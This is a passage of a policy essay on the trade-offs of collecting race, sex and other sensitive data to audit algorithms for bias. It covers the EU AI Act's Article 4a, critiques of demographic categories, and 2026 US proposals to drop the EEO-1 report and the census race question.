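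Gupta and colleagues also read 531 responses to a government request for advice on carrying out Biden's order. Almost all the respondents wanted more data, and only a handful discussed privacy. These responses are weak evidence of public opinion, because organisations that answer a request about equity are likely to favour measuring it.

The researchers do not propose abandoning the Privacy Act. In *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*, a policy brief on the same work, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that an agency needs demographic data to serve people equitably, so collecting it can satisfy data minimisation. They would let agencies link records to test for bias but keep the testers separate from the officials who run each programme. For example, the Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis could receive census data that the IRS's audit teams would never see.

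Such a separation would protect taxpayers better from a curious auditor than from a government that changed the rules. In April 2025, the Treasury agreed to let the IRS give immigration officers the addresses of some of the taxpayers they wanted to deport. The proposal's safety therefore depends on how hard it would be for a later administration to remove the separation, and on whether the linked records still exist when it tries.

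### Europe's general ban

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bans the processing of special category data unless a listed exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing and analysing them. The special categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify people.

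Article 9's ban does not cover sex or age, so a European company can compare its results for men and women, or for older and younger people, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The ban does affect tests by ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or disability (which the law treats as health data). Inferring these facts does not easily avoid the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name.

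One exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. Another, in Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of "substantial public interest", but only under a European or national law that includes safeguards, so a company cannot invoke it solely by deciding that its own bias test serves the public.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was such a law, but only for some companies. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

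The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The GDPR still applies alongside it.

### The six conditions, applied to a hiring tool

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the text of Article 4a, with its six conditions, (a) to (f). An invented example shows how they work. A German company sells software that ranks job applicants and suggests a shortlist, and it suspects that the software ranks people of Turkish origin too low. The company also runs the application website, so it could ask applicants about their ethnic origin. It could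 seek their consent, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse, so it turns to Article 4a.

Under condition (a), the company must show that it cannot detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It could first submit pairs of fictional CVs that are identical except for a German or Turkish name. If the software treats the names differently, the company has found a fault without asking applicants about their ethnicity. If it treats them the same, it could still mark down foreign qualifications or schools in particular districts, and the fictional CVs would not show how often real applicants had these features. The company would then have a good argument for using real labels.

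Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-using the labels, along with up-to-date security and privacy protection. The limits should make it difficult for the marketing department, say, to copy the labels into its own files. The required protection includes pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. The company might also encrypt the labels, or use differential privacy to limit what its published results reveal.

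Under condition (c), only authorised staff bound by a duty of confidentiality may see the labels, and the company must control and document their access. For example, it could give access to two analysts but not to the engineers who build the ranking software.

Condition (d) forbids the company from passing the labels to other parties or giving them access. The company may tell the employers who use its software about a disparity, but not which applicants are of Turkish origin. This protects applicants from employers who might misuse the information. It may also make independent checks harder, because Article 4a does not specify whether an outside partner like the one Airbnb used counts as another party.

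Suppose the company obtains labels for 4,000 applicants, 400 of them of Turkish origin. The software shortlisted 80 of these 400 (20%) and 1,080 of the other 3,600 (30%). The company finds that the software undervalues Turkish vocational certificates, corrects this and repeats the test, and the gap almost disappears. Condition (e) then requires the company to delete the labels, which it would have had to do earlier if their retention period had ended first. Deletion limits function creep because deleted labels can't be misused. But the company will have to collect new labels to test the next version, and it can't return to the old ones if somebody disputes its findings.

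Condition (f) requires the company's GDPR records to state why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough. The failed attempt with fictional CVs belongs in these records.

The permission covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so the company can use the labels to retrain its software when strictly necessary. A group-aware tool that needed every new applicant's ethnic origin to rank them would be much harder to defend, because the company must delete the labels once it has corrected the bias.

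### Who must test, and who merely may

The company in the example provides a high-risk system, so it also has a duty under Article 10 of the AI Act to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against them. For hiring software, this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the July 2026 regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The permission already applies, so that providers can prepare.

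An employer that uses the software is a deployer, and it too may process special category data under the same six conditions if this is strictly necessary to deal with biases of the same serious kinds. The same applies to developers of systems outside the high-risk list and of general-purpose language models. In Osborne Clarke's text, the permission "does not create any obligation" for any of them to detect or correct bias.

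An employer that never checks its shortlists by ethnicity therefore does not violate Article 4a, although discrimination law still applies to its hiring. Article 4a should reassure companies that want to test but have held back for fear of breaking European law, though it gives other companies little reason to start testing.

### The dispute over the exception

The European Commission proposed the wider exception on 19 November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the AI Act. It described the change as a way of "facilitating compliance with the data protection laws". Companies whose AI systems are not high-risk would no longer have to work out whether the GDPR allowed a bias test.

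The final regulation gives a fuller justification. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. They added that the way a deployer uses a system can create bias, and that systems outside the high-risk list can be biased too. Their example was software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect exclude some groups from a public service.

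Europe's data protection authorities accepted much of this argument. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, supported the extension in principle. The authorities acknowledged that processing sensitive data to find bias creates risks for the people concerned, but also that undetected bias may put the same people, and society, at greater risk. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

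The authorities worried that companies would abuse a loosely worded exception. The Commission's draft had required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate", and the authorities wanted to restore the stricter standard of the 2024 Act. For systems that are not high-risk, they asked lawmakers to limit the exception to cases where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious" to justify using such data, and to give examples. They also found it unclear whether the draft required testing or only permitted it.

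Lawmakers adopted several of these suggestions. The final text applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone and limits the exception to biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination. It also makes clear that it creates no new duty. It does not set the explicit threshold of seriousness that the authorities wanted, and the only example in the regulation's explanatory preamble is permit scoring. A company that makes a film recommendation system, for example, must judge for itself whether the system's biases are serious enough.

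*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the European digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, urged the European Parliament to reject the whole regulation. The groups acknowledged that Article 4a has safeguards, but argued that letting so many more companies use sensitive data to develop AI would make such use normal rather than exceptional.

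They also doubted that the safeguards would work. Article 4a lists pseudonymisation as one safeguard, but the groups cited recent research showing that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. This is a serious weakness in a detailed dataset, where job history, age and town together may identify a person even without a name. It is less of a problem if the company keeps only a few facts about each person and deletes the labels promptly, as the other conditions encourage.

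The groups also worried about supervision. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so regulators will find it harder to notice when a company misuses sensitive data in one of them. The EDPB and EDPS had insisted that data protection authorities would have primary responsibility for supervising use of the exception, and those authorities have powers over any company that processes personal data, whatever the risk category of its software. But Article 4a does not require a company to notify them when it relies on the exception, so the written justification stays in the company's records until a regulator asks for it.

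The exception is only a few months old, so nobody can yet say whether companies will use it widely or abuse it. EDRi and its partners identified the next danger as the Data Omnibus, a separate proposed package of changes to EU data law. It would create further exceptions for sensitive data in AI development, including one for data that a developer considers impossible or disproportionately difficult to remove from a dataset. This exception would let sensitive data remain, whereas Article 4a requires a company to delete the labels when it has finished with them.

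## The objection that group categories misdescribe people

Deleting group labels, as Article 4a requires, protects people from later misuse, but it cannot correct a test that relied on bad labels. Critics of demographic categories raise three separate problems. A person can be put in the wrong category, as when a record lists a man as a woman. The available categories can fit a whole group badly, as when a form gives non-binary people only the choice of "male" or "female". Repeated use can also make a social category seem biological, so that readers attribute a gap between Black and white patients to biology.

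The hardest claim to answer is that people treat the categories as natural. Better methods can correct a wrong label, and a longer form can add a missing category, but neither change stops this.

### People in the wrong category

The clearest evidence of wrong labels comes from software that classifies people's gender from photographs, like the products audited in *Gender Shades*. Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* examined how the researchers behind such software understood gender. According to Vice, Keyes reviewed 58 papers from 30 years of facial recognition research. More than 90% of the time, the researchers assumed there are only two genders, and more than 70% of the time they assumed a person's gender cannot change. In work specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physical more than 80% of the time.

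Software built on these assumptions cannot classify a non-binary person correctly, because none of its labels is correct. It will classify a transgender man correctly only if his face resembles the faces that its developers labelled male. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested services from IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai. They misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary*. CU Boulder's announcement of the study, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), adds that none of the services could classify non-binary people, although such software is remarkably accurate for many other men and women.

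Those products are old now, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender classification. But AI systems still rely on appearance. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. CLIP often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use the pronoun "he".

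An auditor who uses software like this to infer labels will also measure disparities wrongly. Suppose a service works for 90 of its 100 male users and 60 of its 100 female users, and the software mislabels ten typical members of each group. The group labeled male then contains 90 men and ten women, and the service works for 87 of them. It works for 63 of those labeled female, so the measured gap is 24 points instead of 30. Random mistakes like these shrink a gap, but other mistakes can move it in either direction. If the service fails trans men especially often and the software labels many of them as women, the auditor will wrongly count those failures as failures for women.

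With race, it is less clear what a correct label would be. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that "race" covers several different facts about a person. They adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth, which matches each of these facts to the questions it can help to answer:

| | How researchers record it | What it is suited to studying |
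|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question with no fixed options | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box ticked on a form | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking people what race others take them for | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other features | Discrimination, health care |

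A man might describe himself as mixed-race, tick "Black" on a form and look Hispanic to a police officer. None of these labels is wrong, but a study of police stops would need to know how the officer saw him, just as Airbnb needed to know how hosts saw their guests. Andrus and Villeneuve conclude that an auditor should first work out how the unequal treatment is likely to happen, then choose the label to match.

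Auditors often have no such choice, because they inherit the labels. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and researchers have since argued over the right measure of fairness in hundreds of papers. ProPublica's race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and her colleagues asked one of the journalists how the office had decided each defendant's race, he did not know.

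Asking people directly removes much of this uncertainty, since the auditor at least knows whose opinion the label records. But their answers can change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's racial self-identification shifted with their arrest record and class position. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore suggest that organisations that keep labels for a long time let people update them.

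### Categories that hide the people inside them

A label can be accurate and still too broad to be useful. Suppose a service works for 60% of the 100 people in one subgroup and 90% of the 400 people in another. If a demographic form has only one box for both, an auditor sees a single group of 500 with a success rate of 84%. A comparison group at 85% would look almost identical, and nobody would investigate why the service fails 40 of the 100 people in the smaller subgroup.

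Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, found in real patient data that broad racial categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform for the narrower groups within them. American hospital records often say "Asian" for both Indian and Chinese patients, even though diabetes is nearly twice as common among Indian patients. The researchers used data from about 418,000 emergency department visits at a Boston hospital, where patients could choose either a broad group or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This let them divide four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) into 26 narrower ones.

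The researchers tested two published risk formulas and three models of their own. The models predicted whether a patient would be admitted, whether the patient would die or need intensive care, and whether a patient sent home would return within 72 hours. For each prediction, the researchers measured performance in four ways and compared its spread among the broad groups with the average spread inside them. The spread inside the groups was larger in nine of the 12 combinations of prediction and measure, and more than twice as large in some. On several measures, performance varied more among the five Asian subgroups than among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients. Performance for Korean and Southeast Asian patients often differed noticeably from the Asian average. Among white patients, the models performed worse for Brazilians on all three predictions.

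Small groups produce erratic results, and only 500 of the patients were recorded as Korean. The researchers allowed for this with statistical corrections, and the pattern remained when they shrank the broad groups to a similar size. A better objection is that some of the variation would appear even with a good model. Brazilian patients were admitted less often than white patients overall, which alone can make error rates differ. But one of the four measures, how well a model ranks patients by risk, does not depend on how common the outcome is, and it also varied within the broad groups, though less consistently.

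The study covers one hospital, so it cannot show that models serve Koreans or Brazilians badly elsewhere. But it does show that a hospital could find little difference among the four standard groups and still be wrong about many of its patients. Finer categories would help only patients whose records include them, and in 39% of the visits by Asian patients, the record listed only "Asian".

The standard American groups come from politics and administration, not from medicine. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, trace how often the census changed them. The census had a category for "mulattos" in 1870 and added "quadroons", people with one Black grandparent, in 1890. By 1930 it counted anyone with any known African ancestry as Negro. Until 1960, census-takers usually decided a person's race themselves. A 1977 federal directive set five groups, one of which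 combined Asians and Pacific Islanders, and government agencies, schools and large companies adopted them. A 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. In 2024 the government decided to add a Middle Eastern or North African category for people it had previously counted as white.

Supporters of collection can reasonably answer that this history shows categories improving. An organisation can let people tick several boxes or write their own answer, record the narrow groups, and combine them only when a comparison requires it. But each change of categories makes it harder to compare results over time, and using narrower groups makes results less certain and reduces privacy.

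### When a category starts to look natural

Hanna and colleagues would still worry about what happens to patients' answers even if every patient described themselves accurately on a form that suited them. They call the problem reification, which means treating something society invented as though it existed in nature. For example, an analyst divides results by race and finds a gap. The table has no columns for housing, pay or how doctors treated each patient, so readers conclude that race caused the gap. The hospital software that Obermeyer studied did not use race, but it made a similar error by treating lower spending as a sign of better health.

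Andrus and Villeneuve give an example from criminal justice. Developers of risk scores look for facts that predict whether someone will reoffend, but their data usually record only whether the police arrested and charged that person again. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour. A table of "reoffending by race" then makes heavier policing of Black people look like a higher rate of reoffending among them.

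The labels can also change the people they describe. Andrus and Villeneuve borrow the idea of a "looping effect" from the philosopher Ian Hacking. People who learn what marks them as members of a category may begin to act accordingly. A video site that sorts its users into "women" and "men", and recommends different things to each, could encourage the differences it claims to find. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that the danger is smaller when an organisation uses labels only to measure unequal outcomes.

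Image datasets can also make categories more fixed, because every model trained on one uses its list of races and genders. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) urged dataset builders to explain the history of their categories and how their own position influenced the choice.

Benthall and Haynes describe race in the United States as a ranking of people that laws and segregation created and still sustain. They think a designer who cares about racial inequality faces a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from an unequal society and repeat its inequalities, but one that uses racial labels, even to be fair, gives the ranking another official use.

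One proposed solution is to look for segregation directly. Without being told anyone's race, an algorithm would use data on where people live or whom they know to find groups that have little contact with each other. A lender, for example, might find that its applicants come from two sets of neighbourhoods with few ties between them. It could then compare approval rates between the two sets and correct its model if one had a much lower rate.

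Hanna and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but reject this remedy. Neighbourhoods may reveal little about how race works in a courtroom or an office. People would also read the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings. Hanna and colleagues mainly object that race has real effects even though people made it up. An employer who throws away applications from people with Black-sounding names is reacting to race, and a measure that leaves race out may not detect the discrimination.

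This is also the best general reply to the claim that categories are artificial. Money is a social invention, but we can still measure who has less of it. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using racial categories, but to explain how each person received a label and to study what institutions do to people. A hospital that followed this advice would report death rates by race alongside waiting times and the treatments doctors offered, so that readers could consider other explanations.

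### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a more philosophical version of the argument. They use the example of a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. More women had applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

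A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one department accepts 50% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, and both treat men and women identically. Of 100 men, 80 apply to the first department and 20 to the second, so 44 get in (40 to the first and 4 to the second), or 44%. Of 100 women, 50 apply to each, so 35 get in (25 to the first and 10 to the second), or 35%.

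Researchers who study cause and effect, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, draw this as a diagram. One path runs from sex to choice of department to admission, and a direct arrow runs from sex to admission. Pearl proposes treating the direct arrow as intentional discrimination. To measure the direct effect, the researcher holds the department fixed and asks how admission would change if only the applicant's sex changed. In the invented example it would not change, so the direct effect is zero.

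The method assumes that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works this way, and they compare it to religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. On the method's assumptions, every Catholic could start going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. But attending Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it.

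In the same way, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in our society. A woman's choice of department reflects that expectation, so a researcher who holds that choice fixed has removed part of what is being studied. Pearl answers similar criticism by saying that one can reason about a change without being able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the change would produce a different object, just as taking a hydrogen atom away from a water molecule leaves something that can't show how water behaves.

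They argue that no calculation can decide whether Berkeley discriminated until people have debated what belongs to the category of sex and which ways of acting on it are wrong. They do not claim that it did. Their argument is a strong objection to any company that adjusts for occupation, working hours and career breaks until the gap between men and women disappears, and then announces that sex had no effect. It is a much weaker objection to collecting the data. A university can publish both overall and departmental figures without taking a view on what sex is, and people who disagree about discrimination need both.

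### Who decides what counts as unfair

The organisation that holds the data usually decides alone which categories to use, how to measure fairness and what other facts to record. Andrus and Villeneuve regard this as a danger in itself, because the organisation can adjust its system until the gap it chose to measure closes, then call the result fair. Insurers did something similar with "actuarial fairness", the principle that people should pay for their own risk. They used group statistics to justify charging some people more for traits they could not change, which might otherwise have looked like discrimination.

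Companies also tend to prefer definitions that fit into a formula, because they can apply the same formula to every product. Such definitions concern the moment of decision and leave out how people came to be in different positions.

Andrus and Villeneuve would give more of these choices to the people the data describe. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data on their behalf. Disabled jobseekers, for instance, could form a cooperative and agree on how to describe their disabilities. They could let a software company test its hiring tool on their records but refuse to let it use them to predict who would take sick leave.

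The Partnership on AI, where Andrus and Villeneuve worked, later developed similar ideas into its Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines. Under the guidelines, organisations should prioritise people's right to identify themselves, define fairness together with the communities affected, and treat consent as ongoing and revocable.

Indigenous peoples have gone further, because outside governments have so often decided who counted as a member. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control means that a people, as well as each individual, has a say over data about them. Andrus and Villeneuve report that tribes collecting their own data have used their own definitions of membership and resisted outside rules on "blood quantum", which define membership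 by the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Native American.

A tribe has a government that can speak for it, but it is much less clear who could approve a category, or veto a use, on behalf of all women or all Asian Americans. Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that poor people may feel more pressure to contribute data if they are paid for it, and that data from volunteers can expose people who never volunteered. They add that companies have little reason to negotiate with a cooperative unless the law makes them test for discrimination or restricts the other ways of getting the data.

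### FHIBE: consent and self-description in practice

Sony has tried to find out what it takes to collect images of people who give consent and describe themselves in their own words. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes an "ethics nihilism" among developers, some of whom decide not to check for bias because they have no responsible way to do it. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Scheuerman helped build, is a public collection for such checks. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. All of them agreed to this use, and they can withdraw later and keep their payment. Sony has promised to replace withdrawn images as far as possible.

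The participants in FHIBE described themselves. The dataset includes their pronouns, which people usually share more freely than their gender identity, and their ancestry, because racial categories differ from country to country. Participants could choose several answers or write their own. Xiang and colleagues also recorded skin tone, hairstyle, lighting, posture and dozens of other details.

These details help with the problem of reification because they let researchers look for the cause of a group difference. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she", which the researchers traced to greater variation in hairstyles in that group. A developer who knows this can make the software handle changes of hair better, which would help anyone whose hair changes, whereas a developer who knew only about the gap might collect more photographs of women.

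Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and rejected almost two-thirds of them, including 5,855 with faulty consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. Together, these costs come to roughly $74 per published photograph, not counting pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years.

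Self-description also depends on people being honest. Suppliers paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit photographs of strangers. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. It then searched online for 400 of the remaining participants, chosen at random, and removed the 14 it found. The excluded photographs were more likely than the rest to show older and lighter-skinned people.

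Better questions did not solve every problem with categories. When participants gave their ancestry only as "Africa", the analysis counted them in every African subregion, which makes differences between subregions harder to see. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and half of them have nine photographs or fewer. FHIBE is also a sample of volunteers, so although a developer can use it to test a face detector before release, it cannot show a bank whether it is turning away its own customers unfairly.

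## The case for group-blind rules

Sony's volunteers described themselves in their own words and could withdraw at any time, which addresses many of the complaints about privacy and categories. Some people would still object to a group label that was accurate, secure and freely given, because they believe fairness means judging each person as an individual. In their view, a bank or an employer should not know an applicant's race at all.

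When the Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages in 1896, the only dissenting judge, John Marshall Harlan, wrote that "our constitution is color-blind". People who hold this view today conclude that rights belong to individuals, not to groups. If a prejudiced manager rejects a qualified Korean applicant and hires an Indian one, the Asian share of the workforce is the same either way, but the Korean applicant has still suffered discrimination. By the same reasoning, a company that wronged one Black applicant cannot make up for that by preferring a different Black applicant over a white one.

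Supporters of group-blind rules also argue that recording a person's group makes people more likely to use that information. A manager who does not know an applicant's religion cannot easily hold it against her. Once the application form includes her religion, someone will find a reason to look at it, perhaps with good intentions.

The last part of the argument is that people who see a gap may close it without finding its cause. Suppose an employer's software selects 240 of 800 applicants from group A (30%) and 40 of 200 from group B (20%). The ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The quickest remedy is to take seven jobs from A and give them to B. The rates become 29.1% and 23.5%, the ratio rises to 0.81, and the employer looks safe. But nobody has found out why the gap existed, and seven people have lost jobs because of their group.

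In the 1980s the US Labor Department encouraged state job centres to rank people's aptitude test scores only against others of the same race, so a Black and a white jobseeker with the same answers received different scores. In 2004 the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them.

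These cases show that the danger is real, but a government can forbid the bad remedy without forbidding the measurement. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed the race-adjusted test scores and also wrote disparate impact claims, which depend on group statistics, into employment law.

Enforcing equal treatment can itself require group data. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. To check whether universities were complying, the Trump administration ordered them in August 2025 to report their applicants' and students' race and sex along with grades and test scores. Without these data, it would have struggled to show that a university still favoured Black applicants over white or Asian applicants with better results. People who object only to group-aware decisions can accept this kind of reporting, but people who object to recording race at all have to explain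 how else to detect an institution that secretly breaks the rule.

### Where this view meets the privacy view

People who care mainly about privacy can end up supporting the same policies. In 2003 Californians voted on Proposition 54, which would have stopped most state and local agencies from classifying people by race. Its leading supporter, Ward Connerly, called it the Racial Privacy Initiative. He had previously led the campaign that banned racial preferences in the state's universities and public jobs. Voters rejected Proposition 54 by nearly two to one. *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026), from Georgetown CCF, a research centre on children's health policy, raised the possibility that privacy concerns would reduce the data the Census Bureau offers. At the time, the administration was preparing to drop the bureau's race question on other grounds.

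Safeguards that protect privacy may not satisfy people who object to racial classification itself. A company that encrypts its labels, lets two analysts see them and deletes them after the test has dealt with much of the privacy objection, but it has done little to address the fear that the test will push it towards quotas. A table of head counts without names exposes hardly anybody, yet opponents of racial classification think this kind of record pushes employers towards quotas. The US government is now trying to abolish one such table.

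### The proposal to end workforce reports

Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the EEO-1 form with the EEOC every year. Federal contractors must file it if they have at least 50. The form records the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in each of ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2-1 to propose abolishing it, along with five similar reports from unions, schools, local governments and others.

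The EEOC (2026) makes the equal-treatment argument in its proposal. It fears that employers will "mistakenly believe" that the agency punishes statistical imbalances, and will discriminate to correct them. It also warns that others may think the law promises equal outcomes, when it promises only equal opportunity. The EEOC adds that an employer with a balanced workforce may stop looking for discrimination that does exist. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, told the hearing before the vote that the reports "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

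The EEOC cites two recent lawsuits. In one, an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that a hospital company had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex, during a drive to put more women and Black people in leadership. In the other, a court let a lawsuit proceed in which a white man alleged that IBM had dismissed him while paying its executives bonuses for improving representation. Both cases support the claim that employers sometimes treat a group target as a reason to discriminate. They are weak evidence that the federal form is responsible, because the pressure in each case came from the company's own diversity plans, which it could have pursued without reporting any data to the government.

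The commission also criticises the form's racial categories. The data can be used to compare Asian workers with white workers, but not to show that a company favours Koreans over Indians. The categories have also changed in odd ways. The first form, in 1966, counted only four minority groups and left out people from the Indian subcontinent, whom two of the commission's reports counted as white in the early 1970s. Until 2005, the commission preferred employers to identify workers' race by looking at them. Critics such as Hanna and colleagues would recognise most of these complaints, but they want institutions to record race more carefully, whereas the commission would stop requiring this record.

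The EEOC also makes a more ambitious constitutional argument, that a rule forcing employers to sort their staff by race is a racial classification by the government. American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to such classifications, which means that the government must have a compelling reason and must do no more than that reason requires. The EEOC considers most of the data irrelevant to enforcement, because most employers face no discrimination complaint in a given year. When somebody does complain, the agency can demand records from that employer alone.

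Courts have not usually treated collecting demographic data as a form of favouritism. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas rejected a claim that the census race question violated equal protection, distinguishing between collecting demographic information and using race to decide how to treat someone. The EEOC's form differs a little because it requires a private employer to classify its workers, and the Supreme Court has since become stricter about race. But the form itself doesn't decide who gets or loses a job, so the commission would have to persuade a court that the classification alone causes the harm.

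The claim that complaints are enough is the easiest to dispute, because a rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer treated everyone else. Olson and Savage report that the commission has used the forms to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups say the commission would lose a critical tool for finding patterns without the forms. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, accused her colleagues of "kneecapping" the agency's ability to protect workers.

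Abolishing the EEO-1 form would affect tests of hiring software less than one might expect from the dispute. The form counts a company's employees, not its applicants, so it cannot show whom the software rejected. Separate federal guidelines on employee selection cover demographic records that are more useful for these tests, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that the proposal would not change those guidelines. But abolishing the form would end the collection of national data on about 50 million workers, against which a company or regulator could compare one employer's staff.

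Public comments closed on 24 August. The plan was still a proposal when Grossi (2026) reported on it on 12 November in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*. Employers must keep filing until the commission issues a final rule.

### The proposal to drop race from the census

The administration released its second plan on 9 September 2026. The plan would remove questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census and ban any question about sexual orientation. It would also leave many foreign residents out of the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states, a separate change that has drawn much of the opposition. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) says that the count "should be colorblind" and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort it.

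Jensen and Jones write in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States* that race has appeared in every census since the first in 1790, though never in quite the same way. The Census Bureau also has a practical argument for dropping the race question. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that, according to the bureau, a shorter form could persuade more people to respond, and government records can supply some of what the form no longer asks. The bureau would still ask about race in other surveys, including the American Community Survey, which goes to a sample of households each year.

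Civil rights advocates reply that using records would give the government more power to decide people's race for them. This is a serious problem for a policy that its supporters defend as colour-blind, because the government would still hold racial statistics and people would have less say in how they are classified, as happened when Department of Agriculture staff guessed farmers' race. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people their race, or whether records would replace people's own answers.

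Other objections concern everyone who uses the counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) uses heart disease as an example. After adjusting for population size and age, Black Americans die of it at a rate 21% higher than white Americans. The raw counts don't show this difference, since heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 white Americans in 2023. Calculating the rate requires population figures from the census as well as deaths from death certificates. Without the census figures, a sample survey can fill part of the gap, but it is less reliable for small groups and small places.

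Companies depend on the same numbers. *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic* (Anand, Jarosz and Dick, 2026) mentions businesses that use census counts to understand their workforce and customers. In the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026), the market research industry said the change would "hobble" its work. Many methods of estimating race from names and addresses also start from census tables. Paul Starr, a magazine editor whose commentary Grossi summarises, expects birth, death and disease rates to become less reliable, along with most of the surveys that use the census to check whether their samples match the population.

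By late October the government had received more than 108,000 comments. An outside analysis of 52,424 of them found that 86% opposed the plan as a whole. Contreras says such comments are not a poll, because they come from people who feel strongly enough to write. The comment period ended on 2 November, and the plan was still a proposal ten days later. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting* (2026) reports that the administration must tell Congress by 1 April which topics it intends the census to cover. Congress has the final say, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

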